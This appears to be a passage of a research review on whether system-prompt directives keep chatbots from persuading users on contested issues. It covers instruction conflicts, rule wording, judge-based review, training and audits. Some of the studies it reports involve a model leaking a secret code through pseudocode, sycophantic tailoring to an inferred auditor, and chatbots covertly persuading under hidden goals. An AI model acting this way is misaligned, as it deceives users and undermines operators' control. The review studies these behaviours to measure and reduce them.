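A model could pass these tests by refusing to answer, so a high score doesn't show that it explained the dispute. When the system prompt ruled out a topic, partial breaches were more common than complete ones. If the prompt ruled out opinions instead, a partial breach might be a remark such as "there are good arguments on both sides, though the evidence on supply is hard to ignore".

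Results for open models are less reassuring. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 of them with conflicting instructions, varying their order and source. In most conflicts, every Qwen model tested followed a later instruction over the operator's instruction at the start. When OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, followed one of the conflicting instructions, it was usually the operator's. In a chat, the user's question always comes after the system prompt, so a model that favours the latest instruction is a poor choice for an operator who wants neutrality.

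*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found no common pattern among the eight models it tested. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and the rest showed no preference between the two. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. By changing those activations, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on the four conflicts they tested. Both studies used tasks such as formatting, which are simpler requests than asking for an opinion.

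The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues also stops after one user message, but people who want an opinion often ask again. In a sample of Nogueira and colleagues' conversations where an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, the assistants had taken a side by the fourth turn in 96% of cases. They typically began by saying that, as AIs, they had no personal opinions. An operator's ban would presumably lower the 96% figure, but neither study combined a ban with repeated questions.

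That opening disclaimer is a weak defence. It invites the user to prove it wrong, and any later slip contradicts it. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reprints, take a different approach. The model can decline to share its political opinions without denying that it has any. A reply on those lines could be:

> I'm not giving a view on this measure, because this service is meant to help people decide for themselves. Much of the disagreement is about whether protecting current tenants is worth a possible fall in the number of new flats. I can go through the evidence on either point.

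The model can repeat this answer, which tells the user that there is a restriction, if the user asks again. Models seldom disclose restrictions unprompted. Laddha and colleagues looked at replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions and found phrases flagging or hedging the conflict in at most 3% of them.

A persistent user may also stop asking for an opinion and instead request something that contains one, such as a score out of ten for each side's case. Kariyappa and Suh describe a similar failure, in which a system prompt told a model not to reveal a secret code. The user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model wrote in its reasoning that the secret code must not appear in the reply, but then included it in the pseudocode.

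## What works better than a bare prohibition?

A model told not to reveal a secret code has to work out that pseudocode can reveal it too, and a model told not to persuade has much more to work out. An operator can make the task easier by narrowing the rule, turning it into steps, or having a second model check the draft. A developer can also train the model to obey such rules. Disclosure warns the reader without changing the model's text.

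### A rule about accuracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numbers on a narrower rule, which requires a model to use only accurate information. The paper's latest version reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was allowed to lie. In the third, it still had to persuade, but its prompt told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

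| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with the accuracy rule | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

The rule cut the rise in belief by more than 60% and hardly changed the fall. By a rough calculation, about half of that cut came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations and rose by 64% of the usual amount in the rest.

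An accuracy rule therefore limits persuasion that relies on false claims, but still allows persuasion with true ones. GPT-4o still moved people by 11 points when it argued against the theories under the same rule. The two slanted replies about rent control that contained only true sentences would also satisfy the rule.

The accuracy rule takes only one sentence in the prompt. It is probably easy to follow because a model can apply it to one claim at a time, whereas a slant may come from the combination of claims. But the rule's effect depends on the model, which has to know what is true. In the fourth experiment, the prompts explicitly allowed invented evidence, yet GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to defend. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but Costello and colleagues did not test the accuracy rule on those three models.

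### Saying what to do instead

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models programming tasks with six rules each. The models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the rules that went against their usual way of writing code. Writing the rules as short tags instead of full sentences made no detectable difference.

Tang suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", and that spelling out the steps for X might help, but did not test this. The failures don't clearly support the idea, and positive wording alone evidently does not overcome a strong habit. Two web design tasks accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. In one, a positively worded rule told the models to put all styling in a type of file called a CSS Module. They failed in 17 of 21 attempts, although that rule partly conflicted with another that asked for a single file. In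 the other task, the rule banned styling inside the page's code, and they failed in 19 of 21 attempts.

Two later papers tested wording directly. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, requiring a certain comment in every Python function that the model added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways, including a direct version that began "Add the comment" and a prohibition that began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

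| Model | Direct | Direct, with a reason | Conditional ("If you…") | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 77% | 64% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 49% | 36% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |

The figures show how often every new or changed function had the comment. Claude Sonnet 5 complied four times as often with the direct version as with the prohibition, while the difference for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance. A fourth model almost never complied with any version. The researchers tried only one sentence per style, and their prohibition was a double negative that in effect required the model to add something. "Do not argue for a conclusion" requires it to leave something out, so the result may not fully apply.

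The conditional version did worse than the direct one on all three models in the table. This matters to an operator who wants neutrality only on questions where informed people disagree, because the obvious wording starts with "if". The direct version expressed the same condition without an "if", in the phrase "every Python function you add or modify". An operator can do the same by writing "explain both sides of every question on which informed people disagree".

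Stating the desired result plainly may matter more than avoiding negation. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive version. In a further test on nine models, a positive sentence that put the number last scored 36.7%, nearly as low as the "avoid" version at 33.8%. The best-performing versions all contained the phrase "exactly N words".

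### A procedure for the rent control question

For an operator who wants no persuasion, the target is a balanced explanation, and the prompt can describe one:

> For every question about a public policy, first say what the policy would do. Then give the strongest case for each side, in about the same number of words. Next, say which factual claims the two sides dispute, and then name the choice between values that remains. Finally, ask how the user weighs those values.

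A model that followed these steps for a proposed limit on rents might write:

> The measure would limit rent increases to 3% a year in older buildings. Supporters argue that tenants could plan their spending and would be less likely to have to move. Opponents argue that some owners would sell their flats and others would spend less on repairs. The two sides disagree about how many owners would do either, and about how much current tenants' security should count against the choice of homes for newcomers.

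Each side gets two reasons and 17 words. A program could check the word counts and the closing question, but not whether these are the strongest reasons. A model biased towards the limit could still give the opponents a weak argument in their 17 words.

If the user responds to the last step by saying that tenants' security matters most, the model may conclude that the user should vote for the measure. To prevent this, the operator can also instruct the model to reply by explaining how the measure might serve that value and how it might fail to. It might fail, for example, if a landlord sells the flat and the tenant has to move anyway.

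Nobody seems to have tested a procedure like this on users' opinions. The closest evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 follow a balanced format that almost closed the gap in approval between conservatives and liberals. Having the model write a plan before the content may also help, as in the experiment where a skeleton reduced a known answer's influence on the reasoning. The procedure makes replies longer and more alike, and it suits disputes with two sides better than those with four. Each step also adds a rule, and models usually comply less as rules accumulate.

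### Reviewing the draft

A procedure gives a reviewer something definite to check. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested whether five open models could repair their own replies to questions that came with up to ten rules each, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. In the most effective method, the model wrote five revisions of its draft and an LLM judge chose the one that seemed to follow the most rules.

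Given ten rules, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them in its drafts and 70% after revision. The largest gain for any model was seven percentage points, with two rules. The judge that checked the drafts was correct about 73% of the time. A perfect judge would have raised Llama's score to about 75%, so the judge's errors eliminated about half of the possible gain. Revising a draft worked better than writing five new answers. Telling the model why its draft had failed did not help.

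Careless revision can make a reply worse. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, Park (2025) had a Llama model review and correct its own answers. With a simple review prompt and a few examples, a judge preferred the revised answer only 44% of the time. The judge preferred it 64% of the time with Park's fuller method, which checks each requirement separately and changes only the parts that failed. Most of that advantage disappeared when a single prompt checked all the requirements at once. Quality stopped improving after about three rounds, while the time taken kept rising. These comparisons include only answers whose scores the review had already improved, so they overstate the method's benefit.

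*FINEST* (2026), which uses 19,000 sensitive questions in Korean, provides the closest evidence on contested subjects. Detailed feedback on the models' answers reduced the share of sentences with errors by 33%, and people preferred the improved answers 88% of the time. But the errors concerned helpfulness and harm, not persuasion.

#### What the judge would miss

A short calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Let s be the share of drafts that are slanted, d the share of those that the judge detects and r the share of detected drafts that revision repairs. The judge also wrongly flags a share f of the good drafts, and rewriting spoils a share h of those. After one review,

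share still slanted = s × (1 − d × r) + (1 − s) × f × h

Suppose that 20% of drafts are slanted, the judge detects 70% of them, and revision fixes 80% of those it detects. If the judge also flags 10% of the good drafts and revision makes 10% of those slanted, about 10% of replies end up slanted. But if the judge has the same bias as the model and detects only 20% of the slanted drafts, about 18% of replies end up slanted. Repeating the review would not help much, because the judge would probably miss the same drafts again.

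Using a judge from another company only partly helps, since the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had broadly similar biases when they edited posts. Judges may also be too lenient. In Tang's study, a model reviewed the finished code, and when it disagreed with the automatic checks, it was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11. The rules in that study were far more definite than "do not favour a side".

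Missing facts are probably the hardest problem. A judge can compare the wording of each side's case, but it is much less likely to detect that a reply about rent control leaves out repairs. An operator whose service covers a few known topics can give the judge a list of facts that every reply should include, but this isn't practical for a general chatbot.

Review also takes far more computation than rewording. The five-revision method needs five more replies and several judgements for every answer. The user has to wait as well, because the service can't show the beginning of a reply that it may still rewrite.

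### Training on contrasting pairs

Developers can instead show a model two replies to the same question, one that breaks a rule and one that follows it. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did this for banned topics in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities and must not discuss American ones. They had a model write conversations in which the chatbot discussed the banned topic, then criticise the chatbot's last reply and rewrite it to return to the permitted topic.

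They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If c is the context, including the rule, DPO reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(good | c) / P_old(good | c)) − log(P_new(bad | c) / P_old(bad | c))])

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is 0.69. With the study's β of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41 if training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one.

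Before this training, a model with 13 billion parameters mentioned the test topic in 34% of replies, whether or not the prompt banned it. Afterwards, the rate was still 34% without the ban but fell to 15% with it. GPT-4, without the special training, mentioned the topic in 13% of replies when it was banned. The test topics were not in the training data, so the model had learned to obey a type of rule, not just to avoid certain subjects. After similar training on persuasion, a model should therefore still persuade for an operator who wants a debate coach and leaves out the ban.

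The researchers needed 162,000 artificial conversations and about 2,000 hours on a data-centre chip, plus at least ten times as many hours for prototypes. Each ban covered only one named thing. The researchers left bans on whole categories of topic to future work, and an argument is harder to define than a named thing or a category.

#### Later work on training

More recent results show how this kind of training can go wrong. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models gave the excluded answer, here Madrid, 37% to 71% of the time when they knew the answer to the ordinary question. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 40%. The models failed more often when they were more confident of the original answer, which fits Rana's finding on forbidden words. The team then trained Gemma 3 12B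 in several ways and tested it on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

| Training | Avoided the excluded answer | New answer was of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% |
| DPO on pairs | 99% | 53% |
| Example answers | 87% | 99% |
| Adjusted for confidence | 85% | 98% |

DPO almost eliminated the excluded answer, but nearly half of the replacements were the wrong type of answer, such as something other than a city when asked for a city. Training on example answers kept replies the right type but made them repetitive. The most common answer in each category made up about 61% of replies, up from 20% before training.

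The researchers' own method starts from the model's token scores (logits) for the ordinary question and for the one with "not". It then exaggerates the difference:

target score = ordinary score + k × (score with "not" − ordinary score)

The method picks the smallest k, starting from 1, at which another token beats the original answer by a set margin. The margin is larger when the model was more confident, so strong habits get a stronger correction.

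Similar problems could affect training against persuasion. A model that learns only to avoid one-sided replies might become evasive, and one that learns from a few example answers might repeat a stock paragraph about reasonable people disagreeing. The good reply in each pair therefore has to be informative as well as balanced.

*Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to the behaviour an operator wants. It uses a set of 300 answers that people wrote to questions on sensitive topics and improved through rounds of peer criticism. Each answer has a neutrality rating and links to sources for the various views. Training a small number of parameters on this set made a model's answers more informative, diverse and impartial, and the model did as well on new topics as on those in the set. But this training changes the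 model's default behaviour and does not teach it to obey an instruction that only some operators give.

Research on robots suggests that training may also work better than rewording. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), three robot models that had learned only from positive instructions succeeded 1% to 15% of the time when an instruction contained a negation. Training on negated examples raised this to between 69% and 89%. Having another model rewrite each instruction as it arrived worked much less well than training, but that model also had to recognise the objects in view, which an operator rewriting one prompt by hand doesn't have to do.

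Most operators rent a model whose parameters they can't change, so they can't train it. Those with an open model could train it or try activation steering, though the vectors that Chang and colleagues tested did not reliably control persuasion.

### Telling users about the intent

An operator can also try to reduce the persuasive effect without changing the text. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, another saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

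Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no notice, 13.1 when they saw the label and 6.3 when they saw the instructions. After adjustment for differences between the policies, disclosing the instructions cut the effect by 6.8 points, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.2. The label probably failed because people already knew that they were talking to an AI (at least 98% did in every group).

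People who saw the instructions argued back more but did not end the conversation early. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and thought less of the campaign behind it. The researchers warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that whether a notice is honest depends on the organisation that writes it.

Disclosure suits a chatbot whose operator has a position, method or hidden goal to reveal, but an operator who has told a model not to persuade has none of these. A truthful notice would be something like "This chatbot has been told not to take sides", and it could backfire. If the model still leans one way, users who believe the notice may be less likely to question what they read. Nobody seems to have tested this.

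The notice in the experiment also told people which way the chatbot would push, so they knew which claims to doubt. Users and operators may not know the direction of a lean that comes from training. An operator could disclose the lean, for example that the chatbot's answers on rents tend to favour tenants, but would have to measure it first.

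## How can anyone tell whether a model has complied?

An operator can test whether a model follows a directive, or whether its replies favor one side, in two ways. In a text-based test, people or LLM judges read the replies and count persuasion attempts. In a test on people, researchers measure how much the replies persuade participants. Text-based tests are far cheaper, so operators would save money if those tests also predicted how persuasive the replies are.

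The number of times a model tries to manipulate users is not a reliable measure of how much it influences them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both attempts and effects in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in some conversations, an instruction to use particular manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An operator who finds that a directive not to persuade halves the number of attempts therefore can't assume that it halves the effect.

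### Counting attempts

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, the benchmark of 600 claims that Chang and colleagues later adapted. The procedure for each claim is as follows:

1. A system prompt tells the model under test to persuade the user that the claim is true.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the claim is between 0 and 20 out of 100.
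3. The two exchange messages for three rounds.
4. In each round, GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It reads the conversation so far and decides whether the latest message from the model under test is an attempt to persuade. GPT-4o mini separately identifies refusals.

An attempt to persuade is any content with the "apparent goal" of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. "Reinforcing" would cover a model that gives in and argues for what the user already thinks. The benchmark rarely tests this, because every simulated user starts out doubting the claim.

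The judge answers only yes or no, because finer scales did not work. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a particular intensity and asked the judge to identify it. For messages by GPT-4o, the judge was right 86% of the time with two levels and 2% of the time with 100. Picking the exact level out of 100 is hard, but the judge also chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. An operator should probably report the share of replies that contain an attempt to persuade rather than an average persuasiveness score.

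On a sample without refusals, the judge's answers matched the majority view of three human labellers 84% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another fairly well about plainly harmful claims (a kappa of 0.76), less well about controversial ones (0.41) and hardly at all about harmless facts (0.15). When someone doubts a fact, explaining it and arguing for it look much the same. The figure for controversial claims is more troubling for an operator, since a directive matters most on those topics.

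People can do better than this. Experts who rated the neutrality of AI news reports for *NewsBench* (2026) reached 0.72 and 0.79 on a similar measure of agreement. LLM judges have more trouble with hard cases. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, two people rated 50 pairs of replies and agreed at 0.75. Two LLM judges, Claude and GLM-4.7, scored 0.25 and 0.42 lower, mainly because the researchers deliberately included pairs that produced the most disagreement.

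GLM-4.7 found more bias than Claude did, but the two judges ranked the tested models almost identically and reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons between conditions. An LLM judge is therefore more useful for showing that a directive reduces attempts to persuade than for establishing how many remain.

Kowal and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, so the results show how willing models are to argue but not how well they hold back. To test restraint, an operator would replace that instruction with the directive not to persuade, have the judge count arguments in either direction, and add simulated users who are undecided or already convinced. Three rounds may also be too few. When Kowal and colleagues ran ten, persuasion attempts became rarer as the conversations wandered off topic, but a user who keeps pressing for an opinion would make them more common.

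A count of attempts also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every question. One remedy is to score paired requests. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a method from Anthropic that gives a model two opposing requests on the same topic, such as an essay for rent control and an essay against it. A judge compares the replies for even-handedness and rates each for refusal and hedging (caveats and opposing arguments). If the essay against rent control has many more caveats, the model is probably biased towards rent control. But a model that argues confidently for whichever side the user picks would pass, even though both replies would break a directive not to persuade. An operator therefore needs both the paired scores and the count of attempts.

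### Why neutrality audits disagree

In 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 contained only left-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

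The newspaper instructed the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, using the language of a ninth-grader (about age 14). A published replication retested two of the chatbots, removing these instructions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's own test | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
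| Replication without any of the prompt | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, for which Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument in favour. The newspaper scored that as balance, but it could equally be false balance.

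The replication does not show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. Under stricter scoring by LLM judges, 73% of its answers in the final version of the test showed at least a slight preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Most of these answers gave both sides, so counting sides misses a lean in how a model presents them. The newspaper's figures may also fairly describe some products, since an operator who limits a voice assistant to 30 words could well get one-sided answers. A neutrality score applies to a model only with the prompt and questions used in the test.

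A model's inference about who is asking can matter even more. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to multiple-choice questions from three political questionnaires. For 500 of the most partisan questions, they compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in earlier surveys.

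| How the question began | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, nearly as often as when the user claimed to be a progressive (87%). When asked to describe the person, they almost always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic.

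Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to suit whoever seems to be testing it. They accept that part of the explanation is probably that the models treated the introduction as a request for a conservative answer. Either way, an audit that uses a single anonymous user is weak evidence of what a conservative or progressive user will read. It is also a poor test of a directive not to persuade, because it makes the model choose an answer, which the directive forbids on contested questions.

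#### Two legal requirements

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The requirement concerns what a model writes, so the natural way to check compliance is to test its output. The result would depend heavily on the prompt, the questions and what the model infers about the user.

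Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A count of attempts can't establish harm, so a regulator would need evidence of effects on people. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to get that evidence. Akbulut and colleagues instead measured milder outcomes, such as whether participants would commit money in line with their new opinion. Article 5 is also much narrower than a directive not to persuade, since it doesn't restrict honest argument.

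### What a lapse does to users

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the experiment on universal basic income, provides the best evidence of how much a lapse matters in ordinary use. Its 3,160 participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against their position, but at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Another 632 had the openly persuasive conversation during the final survey.

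The secret instruction produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation produced a shift of 0.36. The researchers converted these into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. The instruction would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7, and the conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people whose chatbot had the secret instruction had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw the chatbot mention basic income.

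The effect was small only partly because the arguments were rare. Among people who received at least one argument because of the instruction, the estimated shift was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the shift from the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. A brief aside seems to persuade people much less than a discussion of the subject.

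So a stray sentence in favour of rent control in a conversation about household budgets would probably barely change the user's opinion. The 0.36 SD figure is a better guide for a ballot service that argues throughout a conversation on the subject, although that chatbot was trying to persuade and a lapse would usually be milder. Requests for a voting recommendation made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to an Anthropic analysis that the researchers cite. The share would be far higher on a ballot service.

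Even restrained persuasion can also make users trust an operator somewhat less. People in the secret-instruction group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, larger than the change in their opinions.

#### A favourable prompt and a balanced one

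Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pilot that comes closer to testing a directive. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they randomly prompted either to argue that social media is good for mental health and not volunteer any harms, or to give both sides roughly equal weight and not reach a verdict.

In a survey of 2,922 people while the prompts were in use, those who had the favourable prompt were 0.17 standard deviations (SD) more positive about social media than those who had the balanced one. The gap was 0.10 SD three weeks later. By the final survey, nine weeks after the prompts had ended, it was 0.03 SD, which could have been due to chance.

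Most of the initial difference came from two statements, that heavy use harms young people's mental health and that scientists agree social media is harmful. Agreement with each shifted by just under 0.2 SD. Support for banning under-16s from social media shifted by less than 0.05 SD, which could be chance. A test that asked only about the ban would have missed most of the favourable prompt's effect, which was on what people believed about the evidence.

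The pilot shows that a system prompt's stance can affect users' beliefs for weeks. It does not show what the balanced prompt achieved, because nobody used the chatbot without either prompt, and the model might have been just as balanced by default. The researchers also did not register their analysis of the pilot in advance, although they did so for the main experiment.

### How many people a test needs

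Small effects take very large experiments to detect. Suppose that two groups have n people each, and opinions within each group have a spread of 1 SD. The typical chance error in the difference between their averages is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect d has to be about 2.8 times that error, which gives

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. Researchers can reduce it by asking for opinions beforehand, because much of the spread comes from differences that people bring with them. If R² is the share of the variation in final opinions that earlier answers account for, then

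n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d²

| Effect | Size in SDs | People per group | If R² is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 120 | 30 |
| Favourable compared with balanced prompt | 0.17 | 540 | 140 |
| GPT-4o's default influence | 0.14 | 800 | 200 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 13,600 | 3,400 |

An R² of 0.75 is ambitious but achievable. The eight-week experiment used six earlier measurements of each person's views on basic income, and its estimate had a standard error of 0.018. Without those measurements, the 2,566 people who completed the final survey would have given a standard error of roughly 0.04, which implies an R² of at least about 0.75. Even so, the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 SD, and the plausible range for its result runs from zero to 0.069 SD.

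### When influence is acceptable

A large enough experiment can show that a chatbot changes opinions, but not whether the change is objectionable. *DeliberationBench* proposes a standard based on deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. People who disagree about what the public should conclude may still accept this as a fair way for opinions to change.

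The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six models, about either a set of those proposals or travel. On average, opinions moved in directions similar to those in the polls. This association was statistically significant for the proposals about chatbots and for those about national politics, but did not appear with the travel conversations. About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

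If people who hear a fair discussion of a proposal tend to become more favourable to it, a chatbot that has the same effect may simply have informed them. This is another reason not to read a directive against persuasion as forbidding any change in users' views, because that standard would also rule out deliberative polling.

But moving opinion in the same direction is weak evidence of how a model changes people's minds. A chatbot that gave only the arguments in favour of a proposal would score well if informed citizens tend to favour it. The researchers acknowledge that models may work through quite different mechanisms, and advise against training models to match the polls. An association across many proposals can also hide a serious slant on a few of them.

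In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. After the conversations with models, it was 0.03 points wider, which is no detectable change. The researchers suggest that models may be more likely than human opponents to tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this. If so, a model's average influence could meet the benchmark even if the model confirmed each side in its existing opinion.

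The standard is also open to dispute. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing. Old polls become unreliable as the facts change, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model with better information could justifiably move opinion away from the poll's result.

### A test of the directive

An experiment on the directive would run one model with two system prompts that differ only in whether they include the instruction not to persuade. It should cover several kinds of topic, such as rent control, the death penalty, a choice between two laptops, and whether vaccines cause autism. The model should state the evidence on vaccines plainly under both prompts, and the directive has failed if it stops the model from doing so.

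The researchers could begin by simulating a supporter, an opponent and an undecided person for each topic. Each simulated user would ask a neutral question, then a loaded one, then press several times for an opinion. Two LLM judges from different companies would record any verdict, one-sided argument, slanted technique or refusal. The judges would not be told which prompt was in use, and people would check the replies on which they disagreed. Showing that attempts to persuade are rare would take many conversations. If n independent conversations contain no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 conversations can rule out only a rate above about 1%.

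This stage would also show which way the model's answers lean on each topic without the directive. The researchers should record those directions before recruiting participants, because otherwise a left lean on one topic and a right lean on another would cancel out in the average.

Researchers would randomly assign people to talk to the model with the directive, talk to it without the directive, or chat with it about travel. Participants would give their opinions before the conversation, right after it and a month later. If the model's default influence is 0.14 SD and the directive removes half of it, the study would need about 800 people per group, assuming that participants' earlier answers account for three quarters of the variation in their later ones. Measuring the effect separately for each topic would require about 800 people per group for every topic.

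The researchers would measure usefulness by asking everyone to give the best argument for each side and answer factual questions about the topic. The three measures together would help explain the result on the contested topics.

| Attempts under the directive | Shift in opinion | What users learn | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Smaller | As much | The directive works |
| Fewer | Smaller | Less | The model has become evasive |
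| Fewer | Unchanged | As much | Balanced facts change minds, or the judges miss a slant |
| As many | Unchanged | As much | The model ignores the directive |

The third row has two explanations with opposite implications for the operator. To tell them apart, the researchers could have another group read a briefing approved by both supporters and opponents, as in a deliberative poll. If the chatbot's users and the briefing's readers ended up with similar opinions, the facts would be the likelier cause. If the chatbot's users moved further toward the lean the researchers had recorded, the judges had probably missed a slant.
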